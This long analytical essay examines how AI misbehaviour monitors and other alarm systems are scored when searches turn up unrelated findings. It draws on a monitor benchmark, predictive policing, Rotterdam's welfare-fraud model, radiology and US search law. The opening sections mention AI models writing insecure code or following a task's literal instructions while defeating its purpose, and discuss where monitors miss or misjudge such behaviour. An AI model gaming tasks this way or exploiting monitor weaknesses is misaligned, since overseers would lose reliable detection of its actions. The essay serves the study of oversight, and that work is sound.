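Tests of AI monitors can leave out the monitor's reasons. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI models, such as writing insecure code or following a task's literal instructions while defeating its purpose, with a harmless response to the same kind of request. The study tested 22 language models as monitors.

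The benchmark reports the share of misbehaviour that a monitor misses and the share of harmless responses that it flags. In both measures, a flag counts as correct if misbehaviour is present, whatever reason the monitor gives. If a monitor flags insecure code on the mistaken grounds that the code leaks a password, the flag still counts as correct.

The harmless versions help expose some wrong reasons. If a monitor objects to something found in both versions, such as an alarming word in the request, it will also flag the harmless one, which counts as a false alarm. But the pairing can't expose a wrong reason that applies only to the bad version. Yang and colleagues chose the yes-or-no format because labels are more reliable when annotators don't have to agree on where the misbehaviour occurred or what caused it. They acknowledge that real monitoring is not so simple.

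In one version of the test, monitors had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they reported. With this prompt, they missed fewer violations of safety rules and permissions but raised many more false alarms about them. The researchers suggest that asking for evidence encouraged monitors to read too much into passages that were easy to quote. So a quotation in an alert helps a reviewer check it, but doesn't make the alert more likely to be right.

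### What do developers report?

Developers could show whether real AI monitors are right for the reasons they give by reporting the share of alerts that human reviewers confirmed for those reasons. A search found no developer reports that give this share.

Developers report on other aspects of their monitors' performance. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief, OpenAI's monitoring shows people only the interactions that appear problematic, and the company acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour it misses in ordinary use. Such a measurement would show the monitoring's recall, but not how many alerts were correct about the specific problem they flagged. AI companies also test monitors on artificial transcripts, but the results don't show what share of everyday alerts are correct.

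On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes another kind of flag, for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. AI judges then look for anything the model did that might have caused the change. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI treats this as evidence that a worsening mood is a useful sign of underlying problems.

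That is a fair test for deciding which conversations to read first, since any violation is worth finding. It is weaker evidence that the violations caused the change in mood. Some of the problems the AI judges identified appeared to be imperceptible to users, and a problem that a user can't perceive is unlikely to have upset them. These look more like incidental findings, which the judges discovered because an unhappy user gave them a reason to look.

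## What does a monitor learn when it is retrained on these outcomes?

Developers can use reviewers' verdicts to retrain a monitor, which then selects the next cases to investigate. If "confirmed misbehaviour" covers data leaks, false claims about testing and anything else a reviewer objected to, the new monitor will be trained to flag all of these, even if its alerts are still labelled "suspected leak".

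### From labels to scores

Let x stand for everything the model knows about a case before anyone investigates, such as the time, the place and a description of the person. Among cases that look like x, t(x) is the chance that the target is present, and u(x) is the chance that investigators find something else if it is absent. If investigators never miss a target, the formula for the any-finding rate gives the chance that they find anything in such a case:

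s(x) = t(x) + (1 − t(x))u(x)

Training a model on whether "something was found" pushes its predictions towards s(x). Suppose the model predicts the same probability p for every case of one kind. Under log loss, a common penalty for wrong predictions, the average penalty is −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives p = s, so the best prediction is the chance of finding anything. A model trained on few examples only approximates s(x), and more examples bring it closer to s(x), not to t(x).

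This does little harm if u is the same everywhere, just as two monitors with equal u keep their order. The formula becomes s(x) = u + (1 − u)t(x), which rises linearly with t(x) as long as u is below 100%. Investigators who have time for only the top 1,000 cases will therefore pick the same ones as they would with a model trained only on the target.

Only the probabilities are wrong. When u is 15%, even a person with no chance of having a gun scores 15%, so police who searched everyone scoring above 10% would search everybody.

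If u varies, the ranking can reverse, as it did for the two monitors compared earlier. Raising t by one percentage point adds 1 − u points to the score, and raising u by one point adds 1 − t. For a rare target, t is usually smaller than u, so the score responds slightly more to unrelated finds than to the target itself. This variation is harmless if u is highest where t is highest, for example because the places with the most guns also have the most drugs, but it is a problem if u rises as t falls.

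### Two groups

Suppose police search for guns among people around a railway station (group A) and people outside nightclubs (group B).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a gun, t | 6% | 2% |
| Chance of something else if there is no gun, u | 5% | 20% |
| Score after training on any find, s | 10.7% | 21.6% |

People in group A are three times as likely to have a gun, but the model gives group B twice the score. With the other figures unchanged, B's score exceeds A's once B's u passes about 9%.

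The next table shows what 1,000 searches would find.

| Who is searched | Guns | Only something else | Reported hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 60 | 47 | 11% |
| Half from each group | 40 | about 122 | 16% |
| Group B only | 20 | 196 | 22% |

If the force starts by splitting its searches evenly between A and B and then follows the model's ranking, its hit rate rises from about 16% to 22%, while the number of guns it finds falls from 40 to 20. Every 100 searches it moves from A to B produce about 11 more finds but 4 fewer guns, so the allocation that finds the most guns has the lowest hit rate.

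These figures are for two large groups, assuming nobody changes their behaviour in response to the searches. They show what would follow from such rates, but they aren't evidence of how often real groups differ in this way.

### Why new data may not help

Once police search only group B, every new label comes from group B. If the share of people with guns in group A rose from 6% to 15%, the training data would not show the increase.

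Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients have the definitive test.

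In the two-group example, searching group A again would not be enough to correct the ranking. Officers would again find something on 10.7% of people in A and 21.6% in B, as the model already predicts. The lack of data matters most after somebody notices that the label is too broad, because an analyst who then wants to know where the guns are has no recent searches of group A to consult.

Statistical methods can sometimes fill such gaps. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a way to recover precise results under two conditions. First, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate must be unrelated to the outcome. This condition fails if an officer acts on something the form doesn't record. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of investigation. This fails if a force never searches group A, and reanalysing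 the force's files can't make up for the missing searches.

Retraining can make such a gap much worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately extreme example. A lender has two types of applicant, one of which makes up 90% of the total, and all of them would repay. The lender's crude model has a single adjustable number, and raising it increases the rare type's score but lowers the common type's. If the lender could see every outcome, the best setting would be zero. But if the number starts slightly above zero and the lender accepts only applicants who score zero or higher, it sees only the rare type repay, and retraining raises the number to the highest value the model allows.

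A single round of retraining can move the model as far from the right answer as its settings permit, even when the applicants never change. The labels in this proof are all accurate, but when a monitor is retrained on "something was found", its training data can contain the wrong outcome for the cases it selects and no outcome for the rest.

### Predictive policing

The best-known warnings about such feedback concern software that predicts where crime will happen. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm of one such product, PredPol, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary of the study, reports that the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Estimates based on public health surveys suggested that drug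 use was much more widespread. Police had recorded more drug crime where they patrolled more, and the algorithm would have sent them back to the same places.

Critics objected that people don't always use drugs where they live, so the survey estimates could be a poor guide to where drug crimes happen. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the feedback did not depend on those estimates. If officers find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them, even data that began as a fair sample will become unrepresentative. That reply is sound, but the extra crime was assumed in the simulation, not observed on patrols in Oakland.

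*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback mathematically with an urn of red and black balls, which represent recorded crimes in two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits to each area settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every possible split is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, at 10% and 11%, the officer eventually visits almost only the area with the 11% rate. Adding crimes that residents report themselves weakens the effect but does not remove it.

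Ensign and colleagues also found a correction that doesn't require changing the prediction software. The police leave out of the training data a larger share of the discoveries from areas that officers visit more often. Suppose crime is equally common in two areas, but one gets 90% of the visits and the other gets 10%. Officers will discover nine times as many crimes in the first. Discarding 90% of the records from the first area and 10% from the second leaves equal numbers. In a simulation of two Oakland districts, the uncorrected urn model eventually sent officers only to the district with more drug use. With the correction, that district's share of visits settled near 56.7%, in line with the estimated rates of drug use.

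The urn counts all crimes alike, and Ensign and colleagues left open how different types of crime would interact. Applying their results to the two groups above suggests what would happen. The last column shows the guns found per 1,000 searches once the split has settled.

| What adds a ball | Feedback correction | Searches of group A | Searches of group B | Guns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any find | No | 0% | 100% | 20 |
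| Any find | Yes | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| A gun | No | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| A gun | Yes | 75% | 25% | 50 |

The correction stops the runaway feedback, but with the broad label, two-thirds of the searches still go to the group with fewer guns. Counting only guns helps more in this example, even without the correction. The figure of 60 guns in the third row is a little optimistic, though, because the example holds the rates fixed. A real force that never searched group B would not notice if guns became common there.

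Later simulations give a less uniform picture of feedback. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with real crime records. It compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, a simpler and older method that sends officers to places with many recent crimes. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its distribution of officers between neighbourhoods became less equal over time in every scenario. Hot spots policing had similar problems. Racial bias sometimes shrank for a while as the pattern of reported crime shifted, rather than growing steadily as it does in the urn model.

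The choice of crimes also changed the direction of the bias. When the researchers trained PredPol on aggravated assaults, it increasingly favoured Black neighbourhoods for patrols. When they used all recorded crimes, the trend was towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the problem of unrelated finds, since it shows that pooling offences can redirect a system. But the researchers chose the broader set of crimes from the beginning, and did not simulate patrols that looked for assaults and made drug arrests instead.

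There is less evidence from actual policing. Semsar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which analysts chose the patrol areas on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The trial found no significant difference between the two in the racial makeup of arrests, but it did not examine long-term use, when feedback would have had time to build up.

### Rotterdam's yearly rebuild

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score people on welfare benefits, and invited those with the highest scores to an interview about whether their benefits were correct. For several years, the city retrained the model annually on new results from its own investigations, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

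According to Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and its code, the system used 315 facts about each person and selected about 1,000 of some 30,000 recipients in an average year. Its training data used the labels "yes fraud" and "no fraud", but "yes fraud" covered both deliberate and unintended breaches of the rules. Somebody who misunderstood a form could therefore get the same label as somebody who hid a job.

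Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's draft report on its "benefit fraud analytics" project, describes a model that predicts any unlawfulness in a benefit, not only fraud. It lists catching more fraudsters as one of the aims. In a pilot, about 40% of investigations of high-scoring people led to a "hit", compared with 30% in a control group. A hit meant that the city ended the benefit or reclaimed money.

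The city ended the benefits of just over 22% of the 151 high-scoring people it investigated and 9% of the control group. In the remaining hits, it only reclaimed money. If the total counts each person once, those hits made up about 18% of the high-scoring group and 21% of the control group. The model's whole advantage over the control selection therefore came from cases in which benefits ended. Neither outcome shows whether anyone had cheated.

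Whether an honest mistake was an incidental finding depends on what the interviews were for. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an independent committee's advice on the model, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) point out that a re-examination is formally not a fraud investigation, which requires concrete evidence and a separate procedure. On that view, the interviews were meant to find mistakes too. Mistakes were incidental only to the aim of catching fraudsters, although the project was named after that aim.

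If confusing paperwork causes more breaches than deceit does, a model trained on this label could learn to flag people who struggle with paperwork. Lighthouse Reports found a pattern consistent with this. When its journalists changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. But the same pattern could arise if earlier investigations had concentrated on people with poor Dutch, or if the model had learned a chance correlation in its training data.

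The training data were also a skewed sample of recipients. About half had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, although a representative set of the same size would have contained about 880. Yet the model relied on age more than on any other fact, and gave young people higher scores. Rotterdam did investigate some people at random, which should have limited the feedback. But it mixed the results of those investigations with results from the risk model and from themed investigations, some of which targeted particular groups.

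Rotterdam last used the model in 2021. That year the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that the model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy, which can stand in for a migrant background. The office also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Rotterdam had changed the model's variables four times by then, and told Lighthouse Reports that it could not eliminate the bias. It later abandoned a successor because it could not rule out bias in that model either.

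Rotterdam's city government retrained a model on a label of this kind and used it to choose people for investigation. The formula predicts that yearly retraining would move the model from fraud towards mistakes, but outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, because Lighthouse Reports never received the labels. The city acknowledged that the range of possible breaches was a basic difficulty, but it did not give the label's breadth as its reason for dropping the model.

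### When the search stops too early

Separate labels for each kind of finding can solve this problem only if investigators finish the search. An officer who finds cannabis in a man's pocket may arrest him without checking his bag, which contains a gun. Recording the result as "cannabis, no gun" then trains the model to predict that people like him don't carry guns, whereas the broad label "something found" would have been accurate.

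Radiologists have worried about a similar error since the 1960s. They called it satisfaction of search, because they thought that a doctor who had found one abnormality felt satisfied and stopped looking. Nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. In the first test, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one, according to the review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. They did miss the extra abnormalities, but apparently not because they had stopped early.

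In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the question with a task called "Ghosts in the Forest". Participants searched photographs of dense woodland for faint, semi-transparent faces. Some pictures contained a face that was easy to find, some a hard one, and some both. The researchers made the single-face pictures by removing one face from a two-face picture, so the hard face was identical whether or not the easy one was present.

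| | Hard face found when alone | Hard face found alongside an easy one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people without medical training | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

This time people did stop early. When participants without medical training missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face to find, but 12.8 seconds if they had already found an easy one. Those who searched longer after finding an easy face also tended to find more of the hard ones. The radiologists' results are less certain because there were fewer of them than the 40 participants the researchers had estimated they needed.

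People may also miss a second target because finding the first prepares the eye for more of the same, or uses up attention that the second needs. If so, telling them to keep looking would solve only part of the problem. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review of errors in reading breast scans, recommends that radiologists check the whole image systematically before concentrating on the main finding. It describes a 48-year-old woman with a tumour in her right breast whose doctors had overlooked a sign of a second tumour, in her left breast, on the same mammogram.

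Officers sometimes miss a gun because they found another item first, which lowers the rate of guns in the training data. Let v be the share of people with a gun who also have something else on them, and m the share of those people whose gun officers miss for this reason. The recorded rate of guns is then t(1 − vm) instead of the true rate t. This error is largest where unrelated finds are common, and it lowers the monitor's scores, whereas the broad label raises them.

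Suppose 5% of one group have guns, and 60% of those people also have drugs. In a second group, 4% have guns, and 5% of those people also have drugs. If officers miss half of the guns after finding drugs, they will record guns on 3.5% of the first group and 3.9% of the second, which reverses the ranking. The loss was smaller in the ghost task, where the radiologists found 27% fewer of the hard faces when an easy one was present. A loss of that size would leave the first group ahead, at 4.2% to 3.9%.

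We can't assume these percentages apply to police searches, because searching a person is different from searching a photograph. Finding drugs may make an officer search more thoroughly, or lead to an arrest and a second search at the station. If so, the records would miss more guns among people who had nothing else on them.

### Repairing the training data

A developer who wants a model to find guns can train it on whether officers found a gun, and predict other finds separately. In the two-group example, this gives the correct scores of 6% and 2%. However, it leaves the model with fewer positive examples to learn from. If officers split 1,000 searches evenly between the groups, they make about 162 finds of any kind but find only 40 guns. After 50 searches of each group, the standard error of the difference between their gun rates is 3.9 percentage points, almost as large as the true difference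 of 4. After 500 searches of each, it is 1.2 points.

The separate label needs a value for cases where nobody checked. Recording an unfinished search as one that found no gun trains the model on the error caused by stopping early. Leaving unfinished searches out of the training data is better, but it gives the right answer only if people with guns are no more likely than others in their group to be carrying something else.

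For old cases, reviewers can relabel the positives and ignore the rest, since an empty search cannot contain a gun that anyone found. They need to estimate only the share of positive cases in which the find was the target. Multiplying this share by the old score gives the chance of the target:

t(x) = s(x) × (share of positive cases like x in which investigators found the target)

In group A, 56% of the positive searches found a gun, and 56% of 10.7% is 6%. In group B the share is about 9%, which gives 2%. A developer could therefore keep the old model and train a second one on the relabelled positives alone. The reviewers must sample both groups, because multiplying every score by a single average share would leave the ranking unchanged. The method fails if the original form did not record what officers found.

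Relabelling cannot supply outcomes for cases that nobody investigated. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious way to train without them. In lending, their method assigns rejected applicants the worst outcome within a range that the lender considers plausible, and uses the real outcome for the others. They prove that each round of retraining stays within a limited distance of the result with complete labels, and that the limit shrinks as the range narrows or the lender sees more outcomes. In their lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as one with every label. However, it addresses only missing labels, so it would preserve the error in a label that counts finding cannabis as finding a gun.

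The most direct remedy is to keep investigating some cases that the model would not choose. El Aazani and colleagues recommend that cities combine algorithms with random samples and expert selection to avoid tunnel vision and feedback loops. The recommendation is based on the committee's judgement rather than a trial.

The two groups show that such exploration can take few searches and miss few guns. Suppose the force sends 900 of its searches to group B and keeps 100 for group A. With the broad label, the 100 searches would only confirm that A has fewer finds. With a separate label for guns, they would turn up about six, with a 0.2% chance of finding none. The force could then reverse the split and find about 56 guns per 1,000 searches, four fewer than if it searched only group A, while still learning about group B.

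Checking people at random may raise serious legal and moral problems, because police usually need reasonable suspicion to search someone and benefit investigations can be intrusive. A company that monitors its own AI agents has an easier choice, because reading a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts takes only a reviewer's time.

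## Should an unrelated finding count for anything?

Training a monitor only on whether investigators found what they were looking for keeps unrelated findings out of its scores, but those findings may still matter a great deal. If an officer searches a car for drugs and instead finds a kidnapped child, the suspicion about drugs was wrong, but it would be absurd to record the search as worthless.

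### Three ways to keep score

One view is that every finding should count in the alarm's favour, because the public benefits whatever the search was for. InspectMind, which sells AI software for checking building plans, makes this case for its own false alarms, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The company's *When 'False Positives' Still Find Real Problems* describes a steel deck that the software flagged because its six-foot overhang might exceed industry limits. While checking the deck, a structural engineer noticed a supporting joist that might break the building code in some other way. The company argues that accuracy figures leave out the value of such discoveries.

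The example is weaker than it appears. The engineer thought the concern about the deck was partly valid, so the alarm was not clearly false. The joist was only a possible problem. InspectMind also doesn't compare the result with what an engineer would notice by spending the same time on a randomly chosen drawing.

The opposite view is that an unrelated finding should count for nothing. If the alarm was about a gun and there was no gun, the alarm was wrong. The police inspectorate's "find rate" follows this rule by counting only searches that turn up the suspected item. Supporters of this measure can also argue that rewarding lucky finds encourages officers to search on thin pretexts.

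A third approach is to treat the finding as a benefit of searching but not as evidence that the alarm was justified. A doctor who scans a patient for kidney stones and finds a tumour can be glad of the scan without concluding that the patient's symptoms were a good sign of kidney stones. Similarly, the US Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to use evidence from an unlawful stop without declaring the stop lawful.

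### Putting a value on the findings

A simple calculation shows what each approach gets wrong or right:

Net value = (targets found × value of each) + (incidental findings × value of each) − (searches × cost of each)

In the earlier example of 2,000 gun alarms, officers find 100 guns and, among the other 1,900 people, 285 unrelated items. Random searches of 2,000 people find 20 guns and 297 unrelated items. Suppose finding a gun is worth 100 points and each search subtracts 4 points for officers' time. An unrelated item could be trivial, such as a little cannabis worth 1 point, or serious, such as a knife worth 50.

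| | Alarms | Random searches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns found | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Only something else found | 285 | 297 | −12 |
| Net value if the other items are trivial | 2,285 | −5,703 | 7,988 |
| Net value if the other items are serious | 16,250 | 8,850 | 7,400 |

Serious incidental findings make both kinds of search far more valuable, but they slightly reduce the advantage of choosing people by alarm over choosing them at random. Both methods find something else on 15% of the people without guns, and random searches include more of those people.

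Full credit would also overrate software that picked people no better than chance. If the other items were serious, the force would credit the software with 8,850 points that picking people at random would also have produced.

Giving no credit leads to a different mistake. If the force ignored the knives, it would value the random searches at −6,000 points and stop them, although on these figures they were worth 8,850. (Whether such searches would be lawful or fair is another matter.)

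Sometimes an alarm leads to more unrelated findings than random selection. If officers found something else on 25% of the flagged people without guns, they would find 475 such items, 178 more than in random searches. If the items were serious, the extra 178 would be worth another 8,900 points. These findings should count in the alarm's favour if officers searched flagged and randomly selected people equally thoroughly, even though the alarm is no better at recognising people with guns.

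InspectMind's best argument is of this kind. It suggests that a tool with 80% accuracy that draws attention to problem-prone areas may be more valuable than one with 90% accuracy that finds only isolated problems. Suppose each tool raises 100 flags, all problems are equally serious, and the second tool's ten false alarms reveal no other problems. The first tool is then more valuable only if more than half of its 20 false alarms lead to another problem. That could happen on a badly drawn set of plans, but InspectMind gives no figure for how often it does.

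### When is a finding evidence for the alarm?

Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that outcomes can be useful evidence about a decision, because bad outcomes can indicate bad decision-making. Lawyers often worry, though, that knowing the outcome will distort a judge's or juror's view of the decision. If Wittlin is right, it seems too strict to say that an incidental finding can never support an alarm.

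An unrelated finding should count in an alarm's favor only if it is more likely after a good alarm than after a poor one. Suppose half of an officer's gun alarms rest on good grounds and have a 40% chance of being right, while the other half rest on weak grounds and have a 2% chance. When there is no gun, the officer finds something else 15% of the time in either case.

Before a search, there is a 50% chance that the grounds were good. If the officer finds a gun, the chance rises to 95%. If the officer finds only cannabis, it falls to 38%, because this happens in 9% of searches on good grounds (0.60 × 0.15) and 14.7% of searches on weak grounds (0.98 × 0.15). It also falls to 38% if the officer finds nothing. Finding only cannabis therefore counts slightly against the alarm, but only because there was no gun, and the cannabis itself makes no difference.

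An unrelated finding does count for something if good grounds for suspicion also make other crimes more likely. If searches made on good grounds found something else in 30% of the cases without a gun, finding only cannabis would raise the chance that the grounds were good from 50% to 55%. The methamphetamine ingredients that William Wheetley found after his dog's alert may be evidence of this sort, since people who make a drug probably handle it too. But a single search can't show whether such a connection exists. That requires records of how often each type of alarm leads to each type of finding.

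### Does a successful search become lawful?

American courts have argued about lucky finds for a century. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need probable cause, roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime, to carry out a full search. They need reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, to stop someone briefly. Under the exclusionary rule, courts often refuse to let prosecutors use evidence from an unlawful search.

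The US Supreme Court's *Byars v. United States* (1927) concerned a search for alcohol during Prohibition. In April 1924, police in Des Moines, Iowa, got a state warrant to search A. J. Byars's house, and the officer in charge invited a federal prohibition agent along. They found no alcohol but did find counterfeit tax stamps of the kind used on whiskey bottles. The agent knew of no state law against having the stamps, so he took them, and a federal court convicted Byars of possessing them.

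The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The warrant application had merely asserted that there was "good reason" to suspect Byars, which was not enough under the Fourth Amendment. The Court held that a search that violates the Constitution "is not made lawful by what it brings to light". Yet it accepted that federal prosecutors could use evidence that state officers had improperly seized while acting entirely on their own. It excluded the stamps because a federal officer had taken part in the violation, not because it thought they were worthless as evidence.

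The US Supreme Court stated the principle more sharply in *United States v. Di Re* (1948): a search "is good or bad when it starts". Officers had arrested Di Re because he was sitting in a car with a man suspected of selling counterfeit gasoline ration coupons, and they found counterfeit coupons hidden in his clothes. These were the sort of thing they were investigating, so the rule applies to correct guesses as well as to unrelated finds.

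If the search is lawful, police can generally use an unrelated find. Under the plain view rule, an officer who is lawfully in a place may seize an item without a warrant for it if the officer has lawful access to the item and it is obviously connected with a crime. In *Horton v. California* (1990), an officer had a warrant to look for the proceeds of a robbery, including some rings. He found none of the proceeds but seized weapons he had also hoped to find, and the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the weapons as evidence.

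The rule does not let officers widen the search. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), police entered a flat after someone fired a bullet through its floor. One officer noticed expensive stereo equipment and moved it to read the serial numbers, which showed it was stolen. The Supreme Court ruled that moving the equipment was a new search that needed its own probable cause, which the officer did not have.

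In these cases, the lawfulness of a search depends on the reasons for it. *Whren v. United States* (1996) weakened that connection by allowing officers to give one reason and act on another. Drug officers in Washington, DC, stopped a car for traffic violations and saw crack cocaine inside. Foley (2012) summarises the ruling as making an officer's motive irrelevant as long as objective evidence supports the officer's actions.

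Pretexts of this kind can make records of alarms meaningless. Suppose an officer who is really looking for drugs stops 100 drivers for failing to signal. All of them did fail to signal, and five have drugs. If the target is the stated reason for the stops, the alarms have a target precision of 100% and the drugs are incidental findings. But if the target is what the officer was really looking for, target precision is 5%.

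### An unlawful stop and an unrelated warrant

In the US Supreme Court case *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an unrelated finding allowed the prosecution to use evidence that it would otherwise probably have lost. After an anonymous tip, Officer Douglas Fackrell watched a house in South Salt Lake City on and off for about a week. He suspected drug dealing because visitors kept leaving after a few minutes. He stopped one visitor, Edward Strieff, and asked what he was doing there. A check of Strieff's identity card showed an outstanding arrest warrant for a traffic violation. Fackrell arrested him on the warrant, searched him, and found methamphetamine.

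Utah conceded that Fackrell had lacked reasonable suspicion for the stop. But the Court ruled, by five votes to three, that prosecutors could use the drugs. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion weighed three factors:

- **Time.** Fackrell found the drugs within minutes of the stop, which favoured excluding them.
- **Intervening events.** The warrant was valid, older than the investigation and unconnected with the stop, and it obliged Fackrell to arrest Strieff. This strongly favoured the state.
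- **The seriousness of the misconduct.** Thomas called Fackrell "at most negligent". Fackrell had not seen when Strieff entered the house, and he should have asked to speak to him instead of detaining him. This also favoured the state.

Justice Elena Kagan objected that discovering a warrant cannot break the link between an unlawful stop and the evidence if officers can foresee finding one. Officers in South Salt Lake City routinely checked for warrants, and warrants are common. California had 2.5 million of them, equivalent to about 9% of its adults. With a background rate that high, stopping people without good reason would regularly turn up warrants.

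Kagan also argued that the ruling gives officers a reason to make unlawful stops. Suppose 9% of the people they stop have a warrant and, independently, 10% carry drugs. In 1,000 unlawful stops, officers would find 90 people with warrants, nine of whom would also have drugs that prosecutors could use as evidence. If courts excluded all evidence from unlawful stops, prosecutors could not use the drugs in any of those nine cases.

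Thomas thought mass searches for warrants were unlikely because people could sue the police, but he said that evidence of them might change the result. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied with examples from other cities. In Newark, New Jersey, police stopped 52,235 pedestrians over four years and checked 39,308 of them for warrants. The Justice Department found that officers had not given adequate grounds for about 93% of the stops with warrant checks.

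The majority separates the value of the drugs from the lawfulness of the stop. This has a practical weakness, as Kagan's argument shows. An officer who wants convictions may care more about whether the evidence is usable than about whether a court approves of the stop. A monitoring team could have the same problem if it records incidental findings separately but its budget still depends on the total. None of the justices measured how such a rule changes officers' behaviour, so the size of the effect remained uncertain.

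### People searched for nothing

Courts see an unrepresentative set of searches. Defendants challenge searches that turned up evidence to get it excluded. People whom officers searched and released have no evidence to exclude, and a count of findings leaves them out too.

Sotomayor described what a stop can involve. An officer may ask to look in a person's bag without mentioning that the person can refuse, and may order the person to face a wall while the officer feels all over their body. If the officer makes an arrest, even for a minor offence, the person may have to undress at a jail and will have an arrest record that employers and landlords can find. She wrote that people of colour disproportionately bear this scrutiny. *Strieff* involved a white man, which she took to show that anyone could be treated this way.

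Adding this burden to the earlier calculation can reverse its result. The 2,000 alarms led to 1,615 searches that found nothing. When the incidental findings were trivial, the programme was worth 2,285 points after subtracting officers' time. If each empty search also placed a burden of 1.5 points on the person searched, the total burden would be about 2,420 points, and the programme would do more harm than good.

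The 285 people with cannabis were also wrongly suspected of having a gun. If the burden on them counts too, 1.2 points per person would cancel the benefit. With serious incidental findings, the break-even burden is about 8.6 points. People can reasonably disagree about the right figure, but reporting only what officers found in effect counts the burden as zero.

Some people would reject this sort of addition altogether, because they think a knife in one person's pocket cannot justify searching someone else without good reason. The Fourth Amendment partly reflects that view, since it requires grounds for each particular search, however useful searching may be overall. InspectMind has an easier case to make, because when its software wrongly flags a deck, an expert loses some time but nobody suffers the indignity of being searched.

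### Can people ignore what a search found?

Judging a search by what was known when it started means setting aside what it found, which everyone in the courtroom already knows. Psychologists have described two biases that make this difficult. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better when it turns out well. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once the result is known, that it was easier to predict than it was.

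In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey ran five studies in which students read about medical decisions or gambles and their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result should not have affected how they rated the decision maker's thinking. But they rated the thinking more highly when the decision had turned out well. The first study had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), showing each person only one version of the outcome, and found the same bias.

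The evidence for one famous hindsight experiment is less consistent. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff reported that people who knew how a historical event had ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who didn't know did. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success from 2021 and two failures, including one from 2025. Other experiments support hindsight bias, so these failures don't refute it, but the effect may be less dependable than textbooks suggest.

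Laypeople have shown a similar effect in experiments about police searches. Casper, Benedict and Kelly (1988), in *Cognitions, Attitudes and Decision-Making in Search and Seizure Cases*, asked 377 students to award damages for an illegal search. Some read that police had found drugs, some read that police had found nothing, and some were not told the result. The students who read about drugs awarded the least. They also remembered the events before the search in a way that made the suspect look guiltier.

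That study concerned incriminating finds in general, while *Search and Reflect*, a short conference presentation by Marshall, Brank and Groscup (2024), compared expected and surprising finds in warrantless vehicle searches. Participants were more likely to decide that the police had probable cause if the search turned up drugs, the expected find, or a gun, the surprising one. The gun also seemed more predictable in hindsight, but the drugs did not. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that a surprising find may strengthen the original suspicion in people's minds as much as an expected one.

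Judges have done better in such tests. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), gave 93 judges a story about a police officer outside a rock concert. The officer approached a parked BMW and thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine, a smell he knew only from a training session years earlier. He could see eye drops, a map and empty beer cans inside the car.

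Half of the judges had to decide whether to grant a warrant to search the boot. The others learned that the officer had already searched it and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that evening. Among judges who did not know the result, 11 of 46 (23.9%) found probable cause, compared with 13 of 47 (27.7%) among those who did.

The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was small, with only about a one in five chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points. The answer options in one version were also confusingly worded. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reported three follow-up experiments on 900 judges, who again ruled similarly whether or not they knew the result.

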